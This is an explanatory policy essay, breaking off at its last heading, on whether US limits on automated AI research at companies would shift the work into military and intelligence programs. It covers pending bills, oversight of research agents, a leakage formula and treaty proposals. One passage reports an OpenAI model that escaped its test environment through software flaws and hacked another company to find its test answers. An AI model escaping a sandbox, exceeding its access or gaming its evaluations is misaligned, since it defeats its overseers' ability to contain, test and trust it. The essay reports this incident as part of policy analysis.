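# Whether limits on private AI developers would push automated research into state security programs

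## Automated AI research and the limits proposed for it

Automated AI research is AI research and development in which AI systems do much of the work, such as designing experiments, writing code and judging results. It is already routine at leading developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development, or deliberately control its speed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, has examined the letter at length. By early December members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI, one of which would let a federal body cap how fast a company's models improve.

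These bills impose duties on companies. A rule that binds only companies would leave militaries and intelligence agencies, which have their own uses for advanced AI, free to do the same research. One objection to such rules is therefore that they would push the work into state security programs, meaning AI development that a military, an intelligence agency or a weapons laboratory runs or funds. The existence or content of some of these programs is classified.

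Here, a "limit" means a binding rule that forbids automated AI research, caps it, or requires human approval for it. Company promises to slow down and reporting requirements do not count as limits.

### From a proposed experiment to a new model

Developers make a language model by adjusting billions of numbers inside a program until it predicts text well, then adjusting them further until it performs tasks well. Much of AI research is a search for changes to this process that produce a better model with the same computing power.

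In automated AI research, an existing model works as an agent, a program that uses a computer and carries out many steps on its own. For example, an agent might read the records of earlier experiments and propose that a model might learn mathematics faster if its training data contained more computer code. The agent then writes the code that assembles the new data, trains a small test model on it, and trains another small model on the old data for comparison. It checks whether the difference in scores is larger than chance would produce, and either drops the idea or requests a bigger test. A company can run thousands of such agents at once.

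IFP divides the abilities needed for AI research into software engineering, which covers the code for experiments and training runs, and "research taste", the judgment of which experiments are worth trying. Engineering has advanced quickly. The length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a person would need, has doubled about every seven months. Evidence on taste is thinner. In one open-ended project at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, AI systems proposed and tested hypotheses on an unsolved problem in AI safety for five to seven days. They achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. The gap is large, but the comparison covers only one problem and two people.

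Ideas that succeed in the small tests are used in a full-scale training run. This stage is successor training, the training of a new AI model by or with an existing one. During pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of the run, the new model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, some of which the older model may have written. Agents watch the run for faults and restart it when it fails. Later, the older model can set practice tasks for the new one and grade its answers. Once the new model passes the company's tests, the company can use it internally, with or without a public release. The new model can then take over the research from the older one, and the cycle repeats with a more capable model doing the research.

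People can intervene in the training of a successor model by choosing which ideas to scale up, reviewing the code, authorizing the large training run, and deciding whether to use the finished model in the research. At Anthropic, human code review has already become the bottleneck now that Claude writes most of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Successor training is autonomous when no human approves the main steps, and full recursive self-improvement occurs when each generation builds the next in this way. According to The Decoder's summary of Anthropic's scenario for this, only computing power would limit the pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30 that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention, though he thinks they may be able to soon.

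### How much of the work AI does now

The most detailed public figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated in September 2026 that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers this estimate as one of three measures for the public to follow, along with the oversight of AI agents and the division of computing power.

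A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its model development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then graded the degree of automation. An obvious weakness of this method is that a Claude model assessed Claude's own contribution. The grades follow a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of the work was fully autonomous.

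The share of tasks that AI does also doesn't measure how much faster the research gets. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole can speed up. If AI instantly did work that used to take 26% of the total time, the whole process would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Larger gains have to come from tasks on which people and AI work together, or from experiments that nobody would have had time to run before.

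METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the speed directly. It found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

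In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About seven weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may conflict less than they seem to. The News International article uses the term for any AI help with designing, training and debugging new models, which is far short of a model building its successor alone. Kavukcuoglu was also giving a judgment, not reporting a measurement.

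Data from outside the companies are inconclusive. IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks had shown no recent acceleration as of August, while Anthropic's own benchmarks showed a steeper trend for its Mythos models. Forecasts also differ. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated full automation by 2028, and a simple METR forecast has AI doing over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, said that knowledge of the subject depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release. The safest reading is that AI now does a large and fast-growing part of the work at one or more leading companies, that people still direct it, and that its effect on the pace of progress is uncertain.

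### What the limits would require

Advocates of limits mainly fear that a sudden acceleration would leave too little time to prepare defenses, and that people would lose track of what the models were doing. The proposals apply to different stages of the research cycle.

A waiting period delays a new model's work on its successor. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for legislation with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, during which it will not use a new frontier model for research on the capabilities of later ones. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly small. He supposes, for argument's sake, that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off;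 at 14 days each, the waits would add 84 days. Amodei answers that the wait may grow, and that even a short one stops a model from starting on the next generation immediately.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as a government moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed within its territory. IFP prefers a conditional rule, under which government would specify which automated research activities carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would steer its staff and computing power toward safety research or wider use of existing models. AI could still improve much faster than it does today under such a rule, so "pacing" can mean anything from a near-halt to a mild diversion of effort.

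Of the three bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to a limit on the research itself. It is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would give powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced AI models. CAISI could require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to model development, and could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" (quoted in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, but no limit would exist until CAISI used these powers.

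CAISI would also have to decide what counts as meaningful oversight. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic monitors agent activity after the fact, with automated systems flagging about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and about 50 of these going on to a human reviewer. A rule could accept this kind of monitoring or require a person to approve each large training run, and the two would restrain a company very differently.

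The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. Models would therefore be tested before a company used them in its own AI research. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also includes civil penalties and leaves states free to set stricter rules. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the President had signed the bill in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, within the period in which company leaders expect full automation.

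Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would apply at a later stage, requiring government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Schiff announced it on December 3 in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. This would write into law what the Center for American Progress describes as the existing practice of government clearance for frontier releases. Requiring approval for release would not by itself stop a company from training a model, keeping it in-house and using it to build the next one.

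Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Like the other two, it would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a power to block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organizations to verify companies' practices. A summary of the original July version from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce who would set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, license the verifiers and receive reports of serious incidents, including loss of control over a model. The July bill text, also from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), defines catastrophic risk as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It counts risks from developing a model as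 well as from using it. The July version would therefore require a company to plan for dangers in its own research, but would not cap how much of that research it could automate.

None of the three bills is law. Other proposals would require only monitoring or disclosure. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems develop later models on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a disclosure framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

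### How the work could end up with the state

Even if Congress forbade companies to do successor training without human approval, such research could continue under the state in three ways.

In the simplest case, the state continues its own research. Many laws contain a national-security exemption for military, defense or intelligence activity, and a law that names only companies has much the same effect. A weapons laboratory already running automated AI research could continue after such a law took effect.

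A government could also hire a company to do the research under a defense contract, and the engineers, chips and models might all stay at the company. If the exemption covered contractors, the company could do research for the military that the law would otherwise forbid.

Alternatively, the government could take over the work. Nationalization means that a government takes ownership or full control of a company or its research. In soft nationalization, the government gradually gains control through contracts, licences and security rules, while the shareholders still own the company.

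Displacement is growth in state research that happens because a limit restricts companies. An exemption that lets an existing state laboratory continue at its old size leaves a gap in the law's coverage, but the law has not added to whatever dangers the laboratory already posed. An exemption also permits a government to expand its research, but for displacement to occur the government needs a reason to expand and the money, staff and computing power to do it.

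Climate economists face a similar problem when a carbon tax in one country drives factories to another, and their measure carries over. The leakage rate is the share of restricted private work that reappears in state programs:

leakage rate = state research added because of the limit ÷ private research removed by the limit

The leakage rate should count only the growth in state research that a limit causes. Suppose a limit removes 100 units of private research, and state programs grow from 10 units to 40 over the next three years. If they would have grown to 30 units anyway because a rival country was expanding its own programs, the limit added only 10 units and the leakage rate is 10%. Counting all 30 units of growth would put it at 30%. Contracts and takeovers also count only if the limit caused them, so a laboratory that a government seizes for fear of foreign spies does not count, even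 if the limit came first.

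## The case that limits on companies would hand the work to the state

People who write about slowing AI usually make this objection in passing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives it one bullet point in a list of ways a pause on AI development could go wrong. He imagines a pause that exempts national security, so that AI work moves from civilian organizations to the military. He thinks this may lead to more destructive uses, less transparency and democratic oversight, a greater risk of coups, and perhaps less competent work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Bostrom doesn't oppose every pause, and under many of his assumptions the best course is to develop human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

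Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote in *d/acc* (2025) that militaries are the most likely source of a catastrophe with superintelligent AI. He added that any safety regulation a government passes "by default would exempt their own military", along with companies that work closely with it. ForkLog reported that he repeated the concern in August 2025.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in a 2025 debate on whether to ban superintelligence (Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*) that nobody can find out whether such a system is safe without building large parts of it. Under a ban, he said, some "specially sanctioned group" would have to do that research, and he feared a monopoly or a governmental cartel. Belrose's earlier *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) predicted that a pause would drive research elsewhere, into illegal laboratories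 and countries with looser rules.

None of these writers sets out every step, but a full argument can combine their points. States want advanced AI, and a limit binds only companies. The state can take up the skilled staff and computing power that the limit leaves idle, and rival countries' programs give it a reason to hurry. The state then does the work in secret, where it is more dangerous than it was at the companies.

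### How the work would move

The US government has shown that it badly wants to use advanced AI. Early in 2026, Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of War, threatened Anthropic over its restrictions on military use of its models. DL News reported that he might designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label normally kept for foreign adversaries, or recommend using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct domestic industry on national security grounds. Grogan (2026) reports in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that the designation came in February.

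Hegseth wanted to use existing models on the military's terms, which is different from wanting to build more advanced ones. There is some evidence that the state would want to do that too. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, a 2025 paper, argues that the gap between civilian and military AI is unusually small, so a military benefits from general research as well as from weapons projects. Forecasters and experts questioned for *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* thought that China's military technology might compel Washington to launch its own advanced AI project.

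Among the past technology projects in the same study, the US government led 57% of those on technologies with both civilian and military uses, but only 23% of AI developments. Where it did lead, it mostly worked through consortia and private contracts, so new state research might well take place inside the companies that the limit had restrained. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also expects governments to become more involved as AI gains strategic importance, but leaves open which dangerous capabilities they would want to control alone.

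The second premise is that a limit would leave the state free, since governments would be the ones enforcing it. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that participants in a 2023 debate thought a successful pause would require governments to enforce the ban on their own companies by monitoring powerful chips at home, and to stop exporting such chips to countries that stayed out. Nobody in that scheme polices a participating government's own laboratories. The bills now in Congress also target companies. Laws differ in how far they exempt defense work, but a government has little reason to restrain itself unless lawmakers insist.

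The third premise is that a limit would leave companies with idle resources that the state could use. If Congress required human approval for every main step of successor training, a company that had been running thousands of research agents would need fewer chips for them and perhaps fewer engineers to direct them. A defense agency could then rent the chips and hire the engineers. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a government project could monopolize the computing power that frontier training requires, shutting out other developers without literally nationalizing them. A limit would make that monopoly cheaper by reducing the companies' own demand for chips.

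How many researchers and chips would fall idle depends on the limit. During a wait of 60 to 90 days, as Amodei recommends, a company would keep its researchers on the payroll and could use the spare chips to serve customers. A lasting ban on autonomous successor training would free many more of both. Some researchers might also refuse to stop. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) allows that monitoring alone might not prevent them from doing restricted work covertly. An exempt state program would give them a legal way to continue.

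Foreign competition would put pressure on the US government to act quickly. If Chinese developers kept improving their models while American companies waited, US security officials would see their country's lead shrink. They can now count on the companies to respond, but under a limit only exempt institutions could do so at full speed. Belrose expected governments outside a pause to promote their own AI research in the hope of leaping ahead. Bostrom adds that even campaigning for a pause could intensify competition, because it draws attention to the technology's strategic importance. Some of this pressure already exists, so foreign competition supports the case only to the extent that a limit would change how the government responds.

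### Why secrecy could make the work more dangerous

Moving research from a company to a weapons laboratory does not by itself make it more dangerous, so the objection depends on the state doing the same work less safely. The main reason to expect this is secrecy.

Companies now let some outsiders examine their models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to give CAISI early access. Such access is useful because developers tend to test for faults they have already thought of. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants outsiders to have far more access. The group's Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that companies should disclose everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can "check the AI company's homework".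 A classified program could admit evaluators with security clearances, but it would have fewer people to choose from, and they could not publish what they found.

Public knowledge of accidents helps other developers avoid them. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of Kokotajlo's views, describes how an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment through previously unknown software flaws, then hacked a separate company to look for the answers to its test. Any developer who learns of this can check whether its own models would do the same. An intelligence agency whose model behaved this way might repair its test environment and tell nobody, especially if it wanted to keep the flaws for its own operations.

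Secrecy also silences critics. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the July letter on pacing, but staff of a classified program could face prosecution for revealing what had alarmed them. Ball has warned against classifying even the oversight of AI and placing it in the intelligence agencies. *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he claimed roughly 15 people were improvising AI governance and bypassing the civilian bodies with the most expertise. Ball had just joined OpenAI, which stands to lose if intelligence agencies control access to its models, but the problem he describes would arise in secret research too.

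Military goals could add to the danger. A company that sells an assistant has commercial reasons to make it refuse requests for help with attacks. A military might train a model to break into enemy computer systems, and if people lost control of that model, it would already be skilled at intrusion. Officers who believe an enemy is ahead also have a reason to cut testing short.

Grogan goes further, claiming that a classified AI track has already split permanently from the commercial one and is developing capabilities that the public cannot see or measure. The claim rests largely on a general argument about how governments treat strategic technology, and is hard to check because the track is said to be secret. If Grogan is right, the classified track developed when there was no limit on automated AI research. Its existence would show that the state wants such work and can hide it, but not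 that limits on companies push the work to the state.

Secrecy also has safety benefits, because a well-guarded laboratory is harder to steal from and a stolen model can end up with people who take no precautions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a public-private project led by the United States and its allies could have better security and higher safety standards than private companies, though it would concentrate power. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* would have the project's board set red lines on how much authority AI systems hold in research. State projects should also be compared with companies as they are, and outsiders see only part of what companies do, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. State work could be much more dangerous than private work, about as dangerous, or safer.

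### The leakage arithmetic

Three numbers are enough to test the objection. Let R be the amount of private research that a limit removes, and choose units so that one unit of private research carries one unit of danger. Let L be the leakage rate. Let h be the danger of a unit of state research compared with a unit of private research. The limit removes R units of danger from companies and adds R × L × h units in the state, so:

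net reduction in danger = R − RLh = R(1 − Lh)

In an invented example, a limit removes 80 units of private research, and a quarter of that work reappears as 20 extra units in state programs. If state work is twice as dangerous as private work, those 20 units are as dangerous as 40 private units, and the limit still achieves a net reduction of 40. If state work is four times as dangerous, they are as dangerous as 80 private units, and the net reduction is zero. The table keeps R at 80 and varies the share that moves to the state and the relative danger of state work.

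| Leakage rate (L) | Net reduction if h = 1 | Net reduction if h = 2 | Net reduction if h = 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 72 | 64 | 48 |
| 25% | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 50% | 40 | 0 | −80 |

R depends on how strict the limit is and how well companies obey it. L depends on how much the state wants AI, how free it is from the limit, how many staff and chips are idle, and how much pressure rivals exert. These conditions work together, so a government that badly wants to expand its research but cannot find engineers will produce little leakage. h depends on secrecy and military goals. Bostrom, Buterin and Ball do not estimate L or h, so their arguments give reasons to expect some leakage but do not show how much.

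The formula also treats L and h as independent, but they may well rise together, because a government frightened of a rival would probably take over more of the work and do it more hastily. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the government is equally likely to be calm or alarmed. If it is calm, L is 0.1 and h is 2, so Lh is 0.2. If it is alarmed, L is 0.4 and h is 4, so Lh is 1.6. The average Lh is 0.9, so with an R of 80 the expected net reduction is only 8. Multiplying the average L (0.25) by the average h (3) would instead give 0.75 and an expected reduction of 20.

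R and L also have to weight research by its danger, because some of it is much more dangerous than the rest. If the state took up a quarter of the restricted work, and that quarter included all the autonomous successor training, a count of researchers or chips would understate the harm. Secrecy could also spread to work that stays at companies and universities. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* warns that governments may impose publication blackouts and restrict researchers' travel. If a limit prompted such measures, they could make the remaining civilian research less safe, and the formula doesn't include that harm.

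### Worse than no limit, or less useful than it looks

The objection can support a strong conclusion, that limits make things worse, or a weak one, that they achieve less than they seem to. The strong conclusion requires Lh to be greater than 1. At a leakage rate of 10%, for example, state research would have to be more than ten times as dangerous as private research. If state research is no more dangerous, a limit can backfire only if the state adds more research than the companies lose. The weak conclusion requires only some leakage into state work that carries some danger, which makes the net reduction smaller than R.

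Bostrom says that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good, but an exemption for national security is only one of the possible faults he lists. Belrose argues that a pause would be harmful on balance, but largely for reasons unrelated to exempt state programs, such as the risk of tyranny from the global government needed to enforce it.

Buterin holds something close to the weak version. He says his worry about militaries is no reason to do nothing, and he looks for rules that would have less of this problem. He prefers legal liability, though he admits it would not solve the problem of militaries. If he became convinced that stronger measures were necessary, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. One way to do this would be to make industrial AI chips stop working unless three international bodies, at least one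 of them without military ties, signed an approval every week. The approval would cover all the chips or none, so a military could not keep only its own running.

The weak conclusion can still be enough reason to reject a proposal, because limits also do harm. In Bostrom's view, a major harm of delay is that people die waiting for medical advances that superintelligence might bring. Suppose a legislature judges the harms of a limit to be as bad as 50 units of danger. If it ignores leakage, it expects the limit to remove 80 units and passes it. With L at 0.25 and h at 2, the limit removes only 40, and the legislature would do better to reject it or extend it to state research.

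## The case that little work would move, or that the gap can be closed

There are three replies to the objection. A state that wants autonomous successor training may pursue it whether or not companies are limited, so the limit may cause little of that work. State programs also rely on companies' models, methods and staff, so slowing the companies may slow those programs too. Finally, lawmakers who dislike an exemption for state programs can leave it out of the law.

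### What the state would do anyway

The baseline argument takes its main premise from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judge that large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but that this may change as governments recognize the geopolitical implications of superintelligence. A program that starts for that reason would have started without any limit on private developers, so it adds nothing to the leakage rate.

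The best reply is that a state can want advanced AI without building it itself. A military that can buy a good model has little reason to train its own. If a limit stopped companies from improving their models, the military could no longer buy better ones, and a program of its own would look more worthwhile. If it then started one, the limit would have caused the program, even though the state wanted AI no more than before.

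A limit can also make a state program start earlier. Suppose a government would have started successor training in 2030, at 20 units of research a year, but a limit leads it to start in 2028. The limit causes 40 units of state research, because the work after 2030 would have happened anyway, unless the early start also made the program bigger. If the limit removes 80 units of private research a year, the leakage rate is 25% over the first two years and 10% over the first five.

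A limit can fail even if it moves little work into state programs. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty begins from the view that if anyone, anywhere builds superhuman AI with present methods, catastrophe is the most likely result. On that view, a state program that builds it would cancel most of the benefit of stopping the companies, even if the limit did nothing to cause this. The limit would mainly delay superhuman AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. How long an American state program would take to catch up depends on how well the state could manage without the companies.

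### How slowing companies could slow the state

A government laboratory that rents a company's model to run its research agents gets better agents whenever the company releases a new version. If a limit delays the next version, the laboratory's agents stop improving too. The companies also train the engineers whom a state program would want to hire.

The US government seems to start from a weak position. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the IFP report on the July letter, concludes that the government lacks the institutions to keep up fully with technical developments that could signal progress toward full automation. But following research takes different skills from doing it, and a weapons laboratory may employ people whom civilian agencies lack.

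Published methods matter less than they used to because companies now disclose very little. Fist and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed results on training scale in 2022. Outsiders now have little understanding of, for example, how much models improve when companies scale up training on problems with checkable answers. A limit can't deprive the state of papers that companies have already stopped publishing, so the reply depends mostly on models and staff.

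Some invented numbers illustrate how strong the effect could be. Suppose a state program advances by 20 units a year, 15 from better company models and 5 from its own work. A limit that halves the companies' progress would cut the 15 to 7.5. The state would then have to raise its own contribution from 5 to 12.5 just to advance as fast as before.

Climate economists call this kind of result negative leakage: a restriction in one place reduces the restricted activity elsewhere as well. Fullerton, Karney and Baylis (2011), in *Negative Leakage*, show how it can arise from competition for resources. Their model has two sectors that share a fixed stock of capital, which can stand for labor as well. When a government raises the carbon tax in one sector, its goods become more expensive and some customers switch to the other sector, where emissions rise. But the taxed firms also replace carbon with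 capital, as when a power company builds wind turbines. They draw this capital away from the untaxed sector, which shrinks. For a small tax increase, the two effects combine as follows:

% change in untaxed sector's emissions = s × c × (σ<sub>U</sub> − σ<sub>Y</sub>) × % tax increase

Here s is the taxed sector's share of all capital, and c is carbon's share of that sector's costs. σ<sub>U</sub> measures how readily customers switch between the two goods, and σ<sub>Y</sub> how readily the taxed firms replace carbon with capital. Leakage is negative when σ<sub>Y</sub> is larger than σ<sub>U</sub>. In the economists' example, s and c are both one half and the tax rises by 10%. Emissions in the untaxed sector then rise by about 4% if customers switch easily and the taxed firms can't replace carbon, and fall by about 4% if customers seldom switch and the firms replace carbon easily.

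Applied to AI, the model suggests that the type of limit matters. If the law requires human approval for each main step of successor training, a company can do more of the research by hiring more reviewers, and it competes with the state for the same engineers. Under an outright ban, hiring can't make the work legal, and the company may let engineers go. The counterpart of σ<sub>U</sub> is how readily a military would accept its own model in place of a company's. The version of pacing that Fist and colleagues prefer would also keep resources away from the state, because companies would move staff and chips to other work instead of releasing them.

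The climate evidence is a reason for caution, since most estimates of leakage are positive. Fullerton and colleagues cite estimates of 10%, 20% and 130% for countries that accepted limits under the Kyoto Protocol, and of more than 50% for a group of northeastern US states that import electricity from their neighbors. *Can a Unilateral Carbon Tax Reduce Emissions Elsewhere?* presents the 2011 model only as a demonstration that negative leakage is possible, without claiming that the model is realistic. Baylis, Fullerton and Karney (2013), in *Leakage, Welfare, and Cost-Effectiveness of Carbon Policy*, also found that whenever leakage was negative in their model, the tax made people worse off, leaving aside the benefit of lower emissions. An AI company that employs many reviewers likewise takes those people away from other useful work.

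This reply fails if the state already holds the weights of a frontier model. With enough chips, a government laboratory can run that model as research agents on its own machines and use them to build a successor. The limit would then hold companies at the level from which the state starts. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon opinion piece, quotes a warning that nobody can stop a person who has such a model from using it. The reply also fails if the law exempts contractors, because companies could then keep building better models for the military.

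The baseline argument and the argument from dependence are hard to apply to the same country. Slowing companies won't much slow a state that can do the research alone, and a state that needs those companies would not have done the research anyway. Leakage is likely to be highest between these extremes, where a government could build a frontier model but hasn't because companies supply one.

### Rules that bind the state as well

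Some proposals do not exempt military programs. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty under which each country would prohibit "civilian or military development" of AI systems above a cap on the computing used to train them. The cap would start at 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. Countries would also prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence for both civilian and military purposes.

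MIRI's draft has much the same effect without naming the military. Each country promises not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone else within its jurisdiction from doing so. It makes the same two promises about training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a level some models had already passed in 2025, and about prohibited research, which can include better methods for training general-purpose AI. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, even when a government does the training.

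The draft agreement allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, because Scher and colleagues expect that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centers. Those sites would still have to show that they were not doing forbidden work. They admit that treating some sites differently could make the agreement look unfair, and they list secret state-backed projects inside member countries among the ways it could fail. The United States and China would also govern the agreement by consensus and would both have to approve short-notice inspections, so it appears that either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. As a partial remedy, each would keep watching the other with its own intelligence services.

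Advances in AI since 2025 have made the draft harder to enforce. Its numerical caps apply to training, but agents do much of automated AI research by running existing models. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. They warned that if models improved before an agreement took effect, checking what they were doing would become harder, and perhaps impossible. A year later, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude was leading a sizable share of the company's research. The draft's ban on research would still cover a military laboratory whose agents were designing a successor model, but inspectors would find that work harder to detect than a huge training run.

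National bills can be less clear about whether they cover the state. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, presents the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs". Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the ban to any "person or entity" and doesn't mention the military. American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise, and it is arguable whether "entity" includes it. The penalties are up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for organizations, which would make little sense for the Department of War. Congress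 could settle the question by adding a sentence that names federal agencies.

### Whether states would agree to be bound

Getting a legislature to pass that sentence would be hard, because legislatures rarely restrict their own militaries in a technology that rivals are also pursuing. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* reports that neither country signed a 20-point declaration on military AI. The declaration's principles, such as human oversight of AI-enabled weapons and clear chains of command, would restrict a military far less than giving up successor training. Delegates cited the wish to keep a competitive edge, and the Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does what is safest for itself and both end up worse off.

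States have nevertheless restricted their militaries when their rivals accepted the same restriction. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the major naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union each had to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads. For chemical weapons, the United States first ratified a treaty that bound the state and then passed a law in 1998 to make companies comply, whereas the AI bills in Congress begin with companies. These precedents suggest that a treaty is more likely to restrict military AI research than one country's law, but only if rivals agree.

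Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that each state would have a strong incentive to defect from a pause, and that even if others could reliably detect cheating, they could not force a large and powerful government to stop. MIRI's draft agreement allows sanctions and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities that are developing superintelligence. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a global halt, also accepts that members may need to use force against a country determined to press ahead. Such threats might deter a small country, but neither the United States nor China could easily attack the other's laboratories without risking a major war.

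Supporters of a treaty answer that states have less reason to build superintelligence secretly than to hide other weapons, such as extra warheads, because a country that builds an AI it can't control may destroy itself along with its rivals. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank, argues on this basis that Britain should ban superintelligence at home and then gather a coalition of states to prohibit it globally. Only governments that believe the danger is real would find this persuasive. Governments that expect to keep control would see a decisive military advantage in superintelligence, and a treaty would let them seize it while others held back.

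MIRI acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist, but thinks a crisis or near miss could change that quickly. It proposes reaching the treaty in stages, starting with a joint promise by the United States and China not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would later notify each other of major training runs, and only then negotiate limits that each could verify. Fist and colleagues want the United States to use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities. Guidelines would not bind either military, so a limit that Congress passed would probably operate without a treaty for at least some years.

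Congress could still close part of the gap without China's agreement by applying the limit to companies regardless of who their customer is. The military could continue its own research, but it could not pay a company to do autonomous successor training that the law forbade. The more the state depends on companies, the more effective this limit would be. It would also give the military a strong reason to lobby for an exemption or to take over a company.

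## The case for putting this research under state control on purpose

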